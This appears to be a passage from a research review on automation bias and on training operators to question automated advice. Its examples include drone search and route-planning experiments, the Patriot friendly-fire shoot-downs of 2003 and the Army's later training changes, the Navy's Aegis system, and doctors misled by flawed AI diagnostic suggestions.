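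Scanning offers little protection against commission errors. It brings operators' eyes to the marked object, where they would probably have gone anyway, but does not help them decide whether the mark is right. A radiologist misled by a wrong AI reading may have looked in the right place. Training on the appearance of targets and their lookalikes addresses that decision more directly. The army's lessons on common false reports are the closest example, although those reports came from the interpreters themselves.

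Kok and colleagues propose that students first look at an image freely and form a diagnosis, then check it systematically, step by step. They cite studies in which people reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, performed better when told to reanalyse the recording after an initial diagnosis. Operators could use the same routine to verify a machine's suggestion. It might suit beginners better than experts, since Kok and colleagues also cite research in which a systematic checklist worsened radiologists' performance, apparently because it disrupted their established way of looking.

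In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked as they flew a simulated drone. An automated monitor of the drone's systems was always right for one group. For two others it was right 60% of the time, tending to give false alerts in one group and to miss faults in the other. A fourth group had no monitor. An experiment on scanning with an automated adviser could use a similar design with an image-search algorithm, teach half of each group a scanning pattern, and give the other half an equally long lesson on something else.

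An experiment on scan training would have to be large. If training raised the chance of finding a target that the algorithm had left unmarked from 45% to 60%, and each person encountered only one such target, the experiment would need about 173 people in each of the two training conditions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person more unmarked targets would reduce that number. But people who keep finding targets that the algorithm missed will soon learn to search for themselves, so the experiment would also be testing the effect of seeing the algorithm fail.

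## Planning aids: teaching operators to compare alternatives before accepting a plan

When an algorithm marks an object in an image, an operator can check whether it is a target by looking at it closely. A recommended plan is harder to check. A route may be safe, legal and fairly fast, and still be a poor choice because a better one exists. To find that out, the operator has to look at routes that the aid has not displayed.

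In air traffic control, designers have built displays that show controllers the solution space, which is the range of actions open to them. *Solution space path planning* (2026) extends the idea to the algorithm that plans an aircraft's path. Many planning aids instead score the feasible plans and display only the one or few that score best. The score is typically a weighted sum of factors such as time and fuel, and it leaves out whatever the designers could not measure or did not foresee.

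### A route that is best only under the programmed score

Suppose that a planner for a cargo aircraft scores each route by

cost = (w₁ × minutes) + (w₂ × fuel)

with fuel in hundreds of kilograms. The designers have set w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 2, so 100 kilograms of fuel count as much as two minutes. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Route | Minutes | Fuel | Programmed cost | Cost with the storm risk |
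|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two storms | 60 | 10 | 80 | 92.2 |
| Just west of both | 66 | 9 | 84 | 84 |
| Far to the west | 75 | 8 | 91 | 91 |

The planner recommends flying between the storms, but it treats the forecast as certain, and the gap might close. If it does, the aircraft has to turn back, which adds 45 minutes and 800 kilograms of fuel, or 61 points. A 20% chance of this adds an expected 12.2 points, which makes the recommended route the worst of the three. The middle route is better whenever the gap has more than about a 7% chance of closing.

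The operator can test the recommendation by changing a weight. Raising w₂ from 2 to 7 changes the three costs to 130, 129 and 131. The middle route now has the lowest cost, but all three are nearly equal, so the original ranking depended on how much weight the designers gave fuel.

Adding a constraint is more informative here. If the operator asks for the best-scoring route that stays 20 miles clear of any storm, the planner drops the first route and returns the second. Avoiding the gap worsens the score by only four points, because the aircraft flies six minutes longer but burns 100 kilograms less fuel, and most pilots would accept that trade-off.

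Neither test shows that the gap might close. The operator has to know that storms are unpredictable and think to ask about it. A badly chosen question can also make the plan worse. If the middle route has some light turbulence and the operator rules out turbulence altogether, the planner will return the far western route, which scores seven points worse and whose only advantage is a smoother ride.

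### How a suggestion changed what pilots considered

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an experiment that posed almost the same problem to 30 airline pilots, who had to reroute flights around bad weather. All the pilots could sketch a route on a map, one waypoint at a time, while the computer worked out the time, fuel and best altitudes. Ten pilots had only this tool. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also displayed a suggestion as soon as each case began.

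The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group explored more than one kind of route in detail, such as one north and one south of a storm. The last row covers a case where the computer's first suggestion was poor.

| | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored alternatives, case 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Explored alternatives, case 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
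| Explored alternatives, case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chose the poor suggestion, case 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route from Portland to the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went north of it. Eighteen of the 20 who could get a suggestion from the computer took its route, whereas six of the ten who sketched their own routes stayed farther from the storm. Both choices were reasonable, so the narrower search did no harm in this case.

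Missy Cummings, who later led the drone image-search study, cited this experiment as an example of over-reliance in a 2004 paper on automation bias. Layton and colleagues thought such labels were shallow and looked for a mechanism. A pilot who sketched a route had to choose each leg, so he zoomed in on the waypoint where the aircraft could either turn towards its destination or continue north. At that scale, he could see how close the turn came to the storm, and he began to wonder whether the forecast was right. A pilot who was given a complete route usually viewed it on the national map, where it looked fine.

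Instructors could use this explanation to teach something more specific than distrust. Trainees could check a suggested route leg by leg, at the scale they would use to draw it themselves, and ask at each turn what would happen if the forecast were wrong. The experiment did not test such a lesson. The pilots spent about an hour and a half learning to use their version of the system, so the differences between groups came from the tools.

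Exploring more alternatives did not always lead to a better choice. In the second case, the pilots who had to sketch explored the most alternatives, but four of them chose a route to the south that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots in that group never looked at the winds, which favoured the north. Nearly all the pilots who received computer suggestions went north.

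The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed to expose a weakness in the computer's planning. The program treated forecasts as certain, so it automatically suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. Nine of the ten pilots who received this suggestion explored another kind of route, but four of the ten still accepted the computer's suggestion.

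Several of the pilots had found the better, western route but rejected it because the display predicted moderate turbulence in its last third. They saw no other plausible option, so they went back to the computer's suggestion without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Telling these pilots to consider an alternative before accepting a plan would have changed little, because they had already done so. They needed to judge both routes by the same criteria.

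Only one of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes accepted the poor one, compared with four in ten otherwise, but this difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.30). Sketching also had drawbacks in this case. Two pilots made six attempts each before settling on a route, and another went all the way around the storms to the east, using 24% more fuel than the western route required. All the pilots worked through the cases in the same order, so practice may explain some of the change in how much they explored.

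Marquez and Cummings described a similar trade-off in a 2008 experiment on planning paths across a planet's surface. People with less help from the automation tried variations by hand to see how the path's cost changed. Those with more help finished faster and came closer to the lowest-cost path, but they were less aware of the situation and showed signs of automation bias.

Airline pilots use advice from current AI systems in ways that resemble Layton's third case. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), some pilots who already had a decision in mind felt that their choice was confirmed when the system recommended the same option. Others accepted its recommendation when they were not satisfied with any of the options. Agreement is useful evidence only if the pilot would have reconsidered after a disagreement, and falling back on the recommendation provides little evidence of whether it is good.

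Some pilots in that study also used quiet periods to prepare for a hypothetical emergency, with a version of the system that supported planning during normal flight. When the emergency came, they could decide quickly. This habit seems well worth teaching because it lets pilots explore alternatives when they have time. They also form a view of the options before the recommendation appears, as in the experiments that ask doctors to decide first.

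### When exploring gets out of hand

Operators can also explore too much. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking targets on a tight schedule. The schedule changed during the mission as new targets and threats appeared. Each person used one of four versions of the software:

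- The manual version listed the schedule in a table.
- The passive version drew it as a coloured timeline.
- The active version also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and recommended delaying particular targets to spread out the work.
- The "super active" version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator cancelled the action, with up to 30 seconds' notice.

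The super active version did best on several measures, including how long drones waited for the operator to act. According to the executive summary, this version also led to more strikes on friendly targets, but the results do not support that claim. The researchers counted strikes on targets that commanders had removed from the list. There were only eight in the whole experiment, the manual version had the most, and the differences between versions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.878). The experiment also could not show that the versions were equally safe, because only three people used each one.

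The operators may still have supervised the automatic firing too loosely. Users of the super active version correctly stopped the drones from arming or firing 13 times, eight of those times by removing the target from the plan instead of using the cancel button. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a sign that these operators understood the situation well. They also suspected automation bias, because the operators readily changed routes but seemed reluctant to interfere with the firing, which they regarded as the computer's job.

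The active version, which was meant to help people think ahead and choose among possible schedules, did worst when the mission changed often. Its users tried to improve the schedule for all four drones far into the future and neglected the drones' immediate needs. When they wanted a particular deadline delayed, they also often kept asking until they got the delay or ran out of time.

The chance that the simulated commanders would approve a request was

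1 − e^(−t/450)

where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request made a minute beforehand had a 12% chance of success. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the operators overestimated such small chances. But each answer took only five seconds, and operators could ask as often as they liked. If the answers were independent, someone who asked every five seconds from a minute before the deadline would have had a 58% chance of approval in the end. Persistence may therefore have been a reasonable way to save one target. The mistake was to spend a minute on it while three other drones needed attention.

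Mitchell and colleagues concluded that it helps to limit the range of solutions an operator has to consider. A designer could do this by highlighting fewer future problems. An instructor could teach operators when to stop looking for alternatives, for example after one comparison or as soon as another drone needs attention. All participants trained for at least 90 minutes and had to reach a minimum standard before the test, but many still had no good rule for when to give up on a target.

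### What operators add when they steer a planner

A later MIT experiment shows how much operators can gain by redirecting a planner. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011), each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for moving targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks by bidding for them. The operator chose which tasks to include in the plan and could tell the vehicles to search a neglected area.

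When the software found a better plan, it prompted the operator to open a comparison screen. This showed the current plan, the proposed plan and a working copy, with coloured shapes for the area each would search and the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks each would complete. The operator could drag another task into the working copy, and the software would recalculate it. If the vehicles lacked the time or fuel for the task, the software removed it from the copy. The operator could therefore test constraints, as in the cargo-aircraft example, with a few clicks.

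Operators who worked with the planner in this way changed about 30% of its proposals. Compared with a "perfectly obedient" operator who accepted every proposal and never added a search, they found up to 50% more targets, and at least 20% more however often the software prompted them. They also searched up to 30% more of the area, but did no better at keeping track of targets or destroying hostile ones.

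This difference probably arose because the planner searched only four waypoints ahead, since longer paths took too much computing. A person could see a large unsearched area on the far side of the map and send a vehicle there. Tracking, by contrast, required fast, precise calculation, which the planner already did well. An instructor could teach operators the limits of the planner's model and encourage them to explore alternatives and intervene where it falls short.

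The 50% gain may not come entirely from comparing plans. All 31 participants were told to review the planner's proposals when prompted, but only nine did so consistently. The comparison uses only those nine, who were also the best performers and may have done better for other reasons, such as their greater experience of video games. A single person played the obedient role and made no changes of any kind, so the result can't show how much of the gain came from comparing plans and how much from adding searches.

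The result for instruction is weaker. After about half an hour of training, fewer than a third of the participants followed the instructions, even though a flashing button and a sound reminded them. Many of the others did not accept plans blindly. Some largely ignored the planner, a different failure that a course on automation bias could make worse. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes to uncrewed vehicles, and none of them was among the nine who followed the instructions.

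The prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) analysed how the interval affected the participants as a whole in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. Rapid replanning could raise their workload and lower system performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and made their own frequent changes did badly on both measures. Even the nine who cooperated found fewer targets with prompts every 30 seconds than every 120 seconds, though 45 seconds was about as good as 120.

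Frequent prompts can take up much of an operator's time. If comparing two plans takes 12 seconds (an invented figure), an operator prompted every 30 seconds would be comparing plans for four minutes of a ten-minute mission, but for only one minute if prompted every two minutes. The operator also has to identify targets, approve attacks and answer messages, so a rule to compare every proposal with an alternative may be impossible to follow at the faster rate.

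### Courses on considering the alternative

The planning experiments mostly show what tools can do. Psychologists have separately tried to teach people to consider alternatives, usually to stop them from favouring what they already believe.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research on whether it deters crime. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. Telling people to be fair did not help, but the specific question made them much less inclined to favour the research that agreed with them. A general warning about automation may also fail because, like the appeal to fairness, it doesn't tell people what to do differently.

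Hirt and Markman (1995) found that people who explained one possible outcome of an event became less confident in it after explaining a second, provided that the second seemed plausible. The second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of what they expected. For a planning problem, this suggests that operators need one other plan they would seriously consider using, such as a route they would be willing to fly, but it doesn't have to be the plan most unlike the recommendation.

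Both of these were instructions for a single session. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested a longer course, in which people either watched a video about several common biases or played a computer game that gave them practice and feedback. Both reduced the biases immediately, and much of the improvement remained at least two months later. The game generally worked better than the video. The follow-up was longer than in any of the automation experiments so far, but the researchers measured bias with written problems much like those covered in the training.

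Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) provided a better test of transfer. They gave 290 graduate students similar training either before or after the students solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The students did not know that the case was related to the training. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the tempting but inferior solution. This is good evidence that the habit can carry over to an unannounced problem, although the students were working on a written case rather than supervising four drones.

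None of these experiments involved automated advice, and there are reasons to expect different results with it. In the death-penalty study, people were defending their own beliefs. A pilot who receives a suggested route may have no opinion to defend and may just not look for another route. Considering an alternative should then be easier, but there is less to remind the pilot to do it. Another reason for caution is that the benefits of exposure to failures in the Berlin experiments did not carry over from one function of an aid to another.

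A fair test would give two groups of operators the same planner and the same comparison screen. One group would practise forming one plausible alternative and judging both plans by the same list of criteria before deciding. The other would practise using the software for the same amount of time. Both would then face cases in which the recommended plan was usually the best but occasionally ignored something important. Suppose the training cut acceptance of a poor plan from 40% to 10%, the same gap as between Layton's automatic and sketching groups. The experiment would then need about 32 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

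### Replacing a good plan with a worse one

Such a test would also have to count the good plans that operators reject. The formula for the value of a check left out this risk. With it included, the expected value of a comparison is

(p × d × L) − ((1 − p) × h × G) − c

where p is now the chance that the recommended plan is poor and d the chance that comparing leads to a better one, while L and c are still the loss avoided and the cost in time. The new terms are h, the chance that the operator replaces a good plan with a worse one, and G, the loss when that happens.

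Suppose that one recommendation in ten is poor, and that comparing plans corrects 60% of these and saves ten points each time. The gain is 0.6 points per recommendation. If the operator also replaces one good plan in ten, losing four points each time, the loss is 0.36 points per recommendation, and the comparison is worthwhile as long as it takes little time. If the operator replaces one good plan in five, the loss rises to 0.72 points and the comparison does more harm than good, even if it takes no time.

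Layton's cases suggest that L and G can be very unequal. The pilots who chose the worse route in the second case lost eight minutes and some fuel. Those who accepted the poor suggestion in the third case planned to fly between two storms that might have merged. If L in the example were 100 points instead of ten, comparing would gain six points per recommendation. Comparing would still be worthwhile for an operator who replaced every good plan with a slightly worse one.

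## The Patriot air-defence system: operator training after the friendly-fire losses of 2003

An air-defence crew may have only seconds to decide whether an approaching object is a missile or a friendly aircraft, whereas the airline pilots in Layton's study could spend minutes comparing routes. Hesitating can kill as many people as firing by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army units using Patriot, a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. The Army then revised its crews' training.

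### The two shoot-downs

Patriot's radar detects objects, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and, after the shoot-downs, led the Army's internal efforts to improve operators' vigilance. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that the first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

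Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any further launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until made ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18. Three people died in the two shoot-downs.

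The crews had some evidence to check. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists what an operator uses to identify a track by hand: its location, its speed, its electronic emissions and its response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The tactical director could also have asked which mode the batteries were in before giving his order. An Army board of inquiry decided that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the board's judgement hindsight bias, because the crews in both cases followed their training.

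Accounts differ on how much the automatic mode was to blame. Hawley treats the Army's reliance on it as the root of the problem. Kahn and colleagues write that in some incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement on a misidentified track. If so, requiring a person to authorise the launch did not prevent the commission error in those incidents.

### Why the crews trusted the system

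Patriot's design was part of the problem. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the traffic is denser and easier to misidentify. The automatic mode was also mostly all-or-nothing. Operators could influence an engagement at only a few points, so they had little opportunity to question the automation they were supervising.

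Patriot's reputation after the 1991 Gulf War made matters worse. Hawley writes that the Army came to trust the automatic mode too much, and then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), the investigating boards also criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Crews learned a fixed response to each thing they saw. Hawley and colleagues thought this suitable for moving and setting up the equipment, but not for fighting an air battle, where the same display can call for different actions.

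Hawley says he warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper, and that one of the investigators later told him it had predicted everything that happened. It's hard to judge how specific the warning was, because the version published in 2005 includes material written after the shoot-downs. More modestly, he says his field can predict the kinds of error people will make with a system, but not when or how often.

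### What a competent supervisor needs to learn

Hawley and colleagues borrowed a division of knowledge from research on expertise in sport:

- Declarative knowledge consists of the facts and rules that govern the situation.
- Tactical knowledge is the ability to analyse the situation, anticipate what will happen and choose what to do.
- Procedural knowledge is knowing how to carry out that choice with the system's buttons and function keys.

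Patriot crews learned facts in the classroom and procedures in a simulator, but had little practice in using the facts to choose an action. In the F-18 incident, for example, the tactical director knew how to ready the launchers, and the crews knew how to obey. But he failed to work out, or to remember under pressure, what the order to ready them would do while the batteries were in automatic mode.

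Operators also need to know how reliable the automation is, what causes its errors and which situations make them likely. Hawley and colleagues cite a recommendation that operators learn to run a system by hand before they supervise it, so that they have some basis for judging its performance. But in the experiments on drone operators, novices who had practised searching by hand made more errors with the automated search.

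The training would continue throughout an operator's career. Operators would first learn to monitor the system and intervene. After some time on the job, they would learn to draw lessons from experience and adjust the system's settings. Finally, after more time on the job, they would learn to plan. Hawley and colleagues took these functions from Thomas Sheridan's general account of supervisory control and did not test whether the order matters.

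### Scenarios, time and assessment

The proposed method was deliberate practice, in which a person works on a skill over a long period under a coach who gives feedback. Hawley and colleagues said it requires valid scenarios, effective reviews after each exercise, and enough time.

Hawley later wrote that the scenarios should be "tough cases" that stretch trainees' skill and their understanding of the system. For example, an instructor might present a track that moves like a missile but follows a route that friendly aircraft use to return to base, and gives no IFF response. It would be a missile in some runs and an aircraft with a broken transponder in others. Trainees would have to look for evidence that distinguished the two. In the review, the instructor could compare the information each trainee checked with what was available at the time, even when the trainee had made the right decision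 by luck.

Training scenarios can't simulate faults that nobody knows about, and instructors may not know how the system would behave during faults they can foresee but have never observed. A course built only on the events of 2003 could become a rote drill, in which trainees recognise the Tornado case and give the expected answer.

*The Human Side of Automation* argues for longer training on the grounds that highly skilled people keep track of a situation with less effort and recover their understanding faster after an interruption. That evidence comes from other kinds of work that Hawley and colleagues considered similar to air defence, so it supports longer training in general better than it supports any particular course length. The paper does not specify how many hours or years proficiency takes.

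Assessment is also difficult. Before 2003, according to Hawley, the Army judged crews by whether they carried out drills correctly. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, described effective supervisory control as soldiers, rather than the automated system, making the final firing decisions. This is a sensible aim but hard to observe, because a crew that weighs the evidence and agrees with the system takes the same action as a crew that accepts the recommendation without checking it.

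Evaluators usually looked at outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile and avoided hitting friendly aircraft. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), an Army-sponsored study, recommended adding standard measures of behaviour that reveals the underlying skills. For instance, an evaluator might record whether an operator queried a classification before acting on it and noticed when the answer contradicted the classification. Evaluators could then tell a good decision from a lucky one, though they would still miss operators who open the right information without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students did.

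### What the Army changed

According to Hawley's 2017 account, the Army accepted that the system is not always right and added oversight of decisions to fire. Instructors also introduced incidents like those of 2003 into training, a form of failure exposure, and taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications.

The broader proposals fared worse. The Army mostly added material to the old courses without substantially lengthening training. Routine personnel practices still moved soldiers out of hands-on roles before they became fully proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when a test departed from its script and presented a situation they had not trained for. One would expect this if the new training had taught crews to handle particular cases but not how to reason about unfamiliar ones. But Hawley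 gives no counts, so it is impossible to tell whether such incidents had become rarer.

Two years later, Drzymala and colleagues found that the Army still taught and evaluated system operation mainly as a set of procedures. They interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, who ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 being the most harmful.

| Problem | Average score |
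|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failure to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Insufficient understanding of one's own role | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one piece of information | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two crew members' jobs at once | 2.8 |

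Most of the soldiers were not very worried about automation bias. They said the Army had stressed its consequences so heavily that they would not simply go along with the system. As with Skitka's briefed students, their awareness of the warning is weak evidence about what they would do. Highly experienced soldiers were less confident, and said operators could over-rely on the system in ways other than accepting a firing recommendation.

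The low score may partly reflect how Drzymala and colleagues categorised the problems. They found that a poor understanding of the system could lead to automation bias, because an operator who doesn't know how a fault affects the radar has no reason to doubt the display. Many soldiers said they had learned much of this on their own, often on deployment. The researchers therefore recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, instead of adding more procedures. They also recommended training crews in each other's roles and in how to divide work.

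Some tools exist for practising judgement. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop module for less experienced crew members, which its developers validated. But doing well on a desktop exercise is different from questioning a classification late in a long shift. Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time in a war zone, and Drzymala and colleagues point out that this kind of vigilance is hard to train outside one.

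The changes to the courses are well described, but their effect on crews is unknown. Neither Hawley, nor Drzymala and colleagues, nor Kahn and colleagues (2024) report measuring crew behaviour before and after the changes, such as how often operators queried the system or accepted a wrong classification.

The combat record cannot show whether better training has reduced friendly fire. Hawley counts two friendly-fire incidents in 11 engagements in 2003, or 18%, but with so few engagements the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2% to 52%. Even if the true rate was 18%, crews would need 15 consecutive engagements without a friendly-fire incident to show, at the 5% significance level, that it had fallen. Patriot did not fire again in that war because the Air Force withdrew the units' authority to engage, even in self-defence. The Air Force still controlled that authority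 in 2017, so a clean record since 2003 could be due to the restriction rather than better training.

### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The US Navy's ship-based Aegis system, like Patriot, can identify threats and fire at them without human input if its operators choose that setting. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how much an organisation can influence reliance on automation.

The Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and its training encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Navy gave more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty and tells sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to investigate an unidentified contact. Even so, if time is short and no correct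 IFF response arrives, they must assume that the contact is an enemy.

The Navy had its own disaster. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested that an attack was likely that weekend. Believing the system would have saved the passengers. Training that only made operators more suspicious of automation could therefore make this kind of error more likely. (Kahn and colleagues also mention research that attributes some of the crew's mistakes to the display and to confirmation bias.)

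The comparison shows that organisations can use similar technology in different ways, and that disasters can happen under either approach. It can't show which approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues do not give the number of engagements or of correct decisions for each system, and they discuss these incidents because the outcomes were so bad. The services also differed in staffing and doctrine as well as training. A Patriot control station has a crew of three, only two of whom supervise the engagement system, so any advantage of Aegis might come from having more people to examine a track rather than from the Navy's training. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it may describe lessons from the disaster rather than the training that the crew had received.

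### How much a crew can consider in seconds

A crew can examine a possible missile only for as long as an interceptor could still reach it in time:

time for checking = time until impact − interceptor's flight time − time to react and give the order

As an invented example, suppose that a missile appears 90 seconds before impact, the interceptor needs 50 seconds to reach it, and the crew needs 15 seconds to take in the alarm and give the order. The crew would have 25 seconds for checking, enough to query the classification and perhaps put one question to headquarters. If the missile appeared 70 seconds before impact, they would have five seconds, and advice to explore alternatives would be of little use.

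When that time runs out, the crew has to act on what it knows. Suppose that an interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a real missile, that a missile which gets through kills 20 people, and that firing at a friendly aircraft kills its crew of two. If p is the probability that the track is a friendly aircraft and not a missile, holding fire is better only if

p × 2 > (1 − p) × 0.8 × 20

With these numbers, p has to be above about 89%. A crew could therefore be minimising the expected loss of life when it fires at a track it thinks is probably friendly. But if allied aircraft are common and enemy missiles rare, p could well be that high even when the software indicates a missile. The crew cannot work this out during the alarm, so it needs to know beforehand roughly how common each is in its area.

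Crews therefore have to explore many of the alternatives before the alarm. They could go over which friendly routes cross their area, how the software might misclassify an aircraft on them, and what evidence would be enough to stop a launch. They could also confirm every battery's mode, a check that might have prevented the second shoot-down. Drzymala and colleagues recommend team scenarios away from the console, where soldiers can discuss the indirect consequences of their actions without time pressure.

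The right amount of checking also depends on the target. Hawley argued against using Patriot's automatic mode for ordinary aircraft, but accepted that a large ballistic-missile attack could overwhelm operators who tried to control every engagement. However, crews depend on the software's classification to judge which situation they are in. When the software misclassified the Tornado as a missile, it also gave the crew reason to think they had little time to question the classification.

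## Doctors and other users of AI advice: courses, warnings and deciding first

Wrong advice has a large effect on radiologists, even though they have much more time than a Patriot crew to question a recommendation and the evidence is already on the screen. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed a new AI system had suggested. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

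| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was simulated, so these figures show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how they work with a real product. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, which should have made the radiologists more suspicious. But no patient's treatment depended on the answers, which may have made them less careful.

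Part of each gap reflects the help that right suggestions gave. Without unaided readings for comparison, we can't tell how much the wrong suggestions lowered the radiologists' accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline. The paper reports that wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline, and that right advice made a correct decision ten times as probable. The latter figure probably refers to odds, because a tenfold increase in probability is possible only if the baseline was 10% or lower.

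The most experienced radiologists were less than three percentage points more accurate than the least experienced when the aid's suggestion was right, but about 26 points more accurate when it was wrong. If the aid were wrong on one mammogram in 100, the most experienced would be right on 81.9% of all images and the least experienced on 79.1%. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice how differently the two groups handled the aid's errors. As with the drone operators, the comparison can't show that more training would make the least experienced perform like the most experienced.

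Omission errors can be just as serious. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, readers caught a median of 39% with the prompts and 71% without them. The test set contained an unusually large number of cancers that the AI had missed.

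The problem may also occur with human advice. In another experiment in the same review, identical wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human expert. If doctors struggle to weigh any confident second opinion, a course on the weaknesses of AI addresses only part of the problem.

### Twenty hours of training, then wrong advice

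*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial to measure how far a language model's errors mislead doctors. The results are in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

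Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians, who did not know which group a doctor was in, graded the doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

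Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with error-free recommendations also had the right leading diagnosis more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%.

These averages understate what a wrong recommendation did, because the second group also received three sound ones. If its doctors did as well as the first group on the sound cases, the share of correct leading diagnoses on the flawed cases was

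(2 × 76.1) − 90.5 = 61.7%

That is a drop of nearly 29 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors. The drop was therefore probably larger among those who read the flawed recommendations.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that the bias persists after training but not what effect the training had. If untrained doctors would have diagnosed only 40% of the flawed cases correctly, the course helped a good deal. If they would have matched the trained doctors' 62%, it had no effect. They might even have reached 70%, if learning to write prompts made the trained doctors more comfortable relying on the model. Measuring the course's effect would require adding two groups of untrained doctors, one given sound recommendations and one given flawed ones.

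Other recent studies have the same limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial of 60 doctors, all trained in AI. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change.

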